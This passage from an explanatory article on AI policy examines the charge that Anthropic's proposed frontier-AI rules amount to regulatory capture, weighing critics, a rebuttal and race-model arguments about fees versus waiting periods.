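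By the end of November, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law on the subject.

### Who gains from restraint

Critics say that the companies calling for limits would profit from them. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. He wrote that audits and evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb," and that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company with $50 billion in revenue, but half the revenue of one with $100 million. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win rules that protect them from competition. UA.News reports that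 a draft bill Anthropic was promoting in Congress became public in October 2026, and that one of the company's main lobbyists then promised to revise it.

Amodei says that the rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier. He leaves the threshold to regulators, so a startup cannot yet tell whether the rules would cover it. Safety advocates add that small models carry risks too, particularly those that users can download and strip of safeguards. The economist Alex Tabarrok also doubts the charge of regulatory capture. He argues that industries usually capture regulators slowly and mostly out of public view, whereas people are debating AI rules in public and are mostly wary of the industry.

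Both sides could be right, since a rule can reduce the danger and also protect the companies that asked for it. In the models of racing, fewer competitors often means a slower race, so any limit that works may also protect incumbents to some degree, which depends on the rule's design. A waiting period lets the leading companies keep whatever they save by not racing. In the running example, a fee on the first adopter delayed adoption just as effectively, but the savings went to the government. A charge that rose steeply with the size of a training run would work similarly, and a startup adapting a small model would pay almost nothing.
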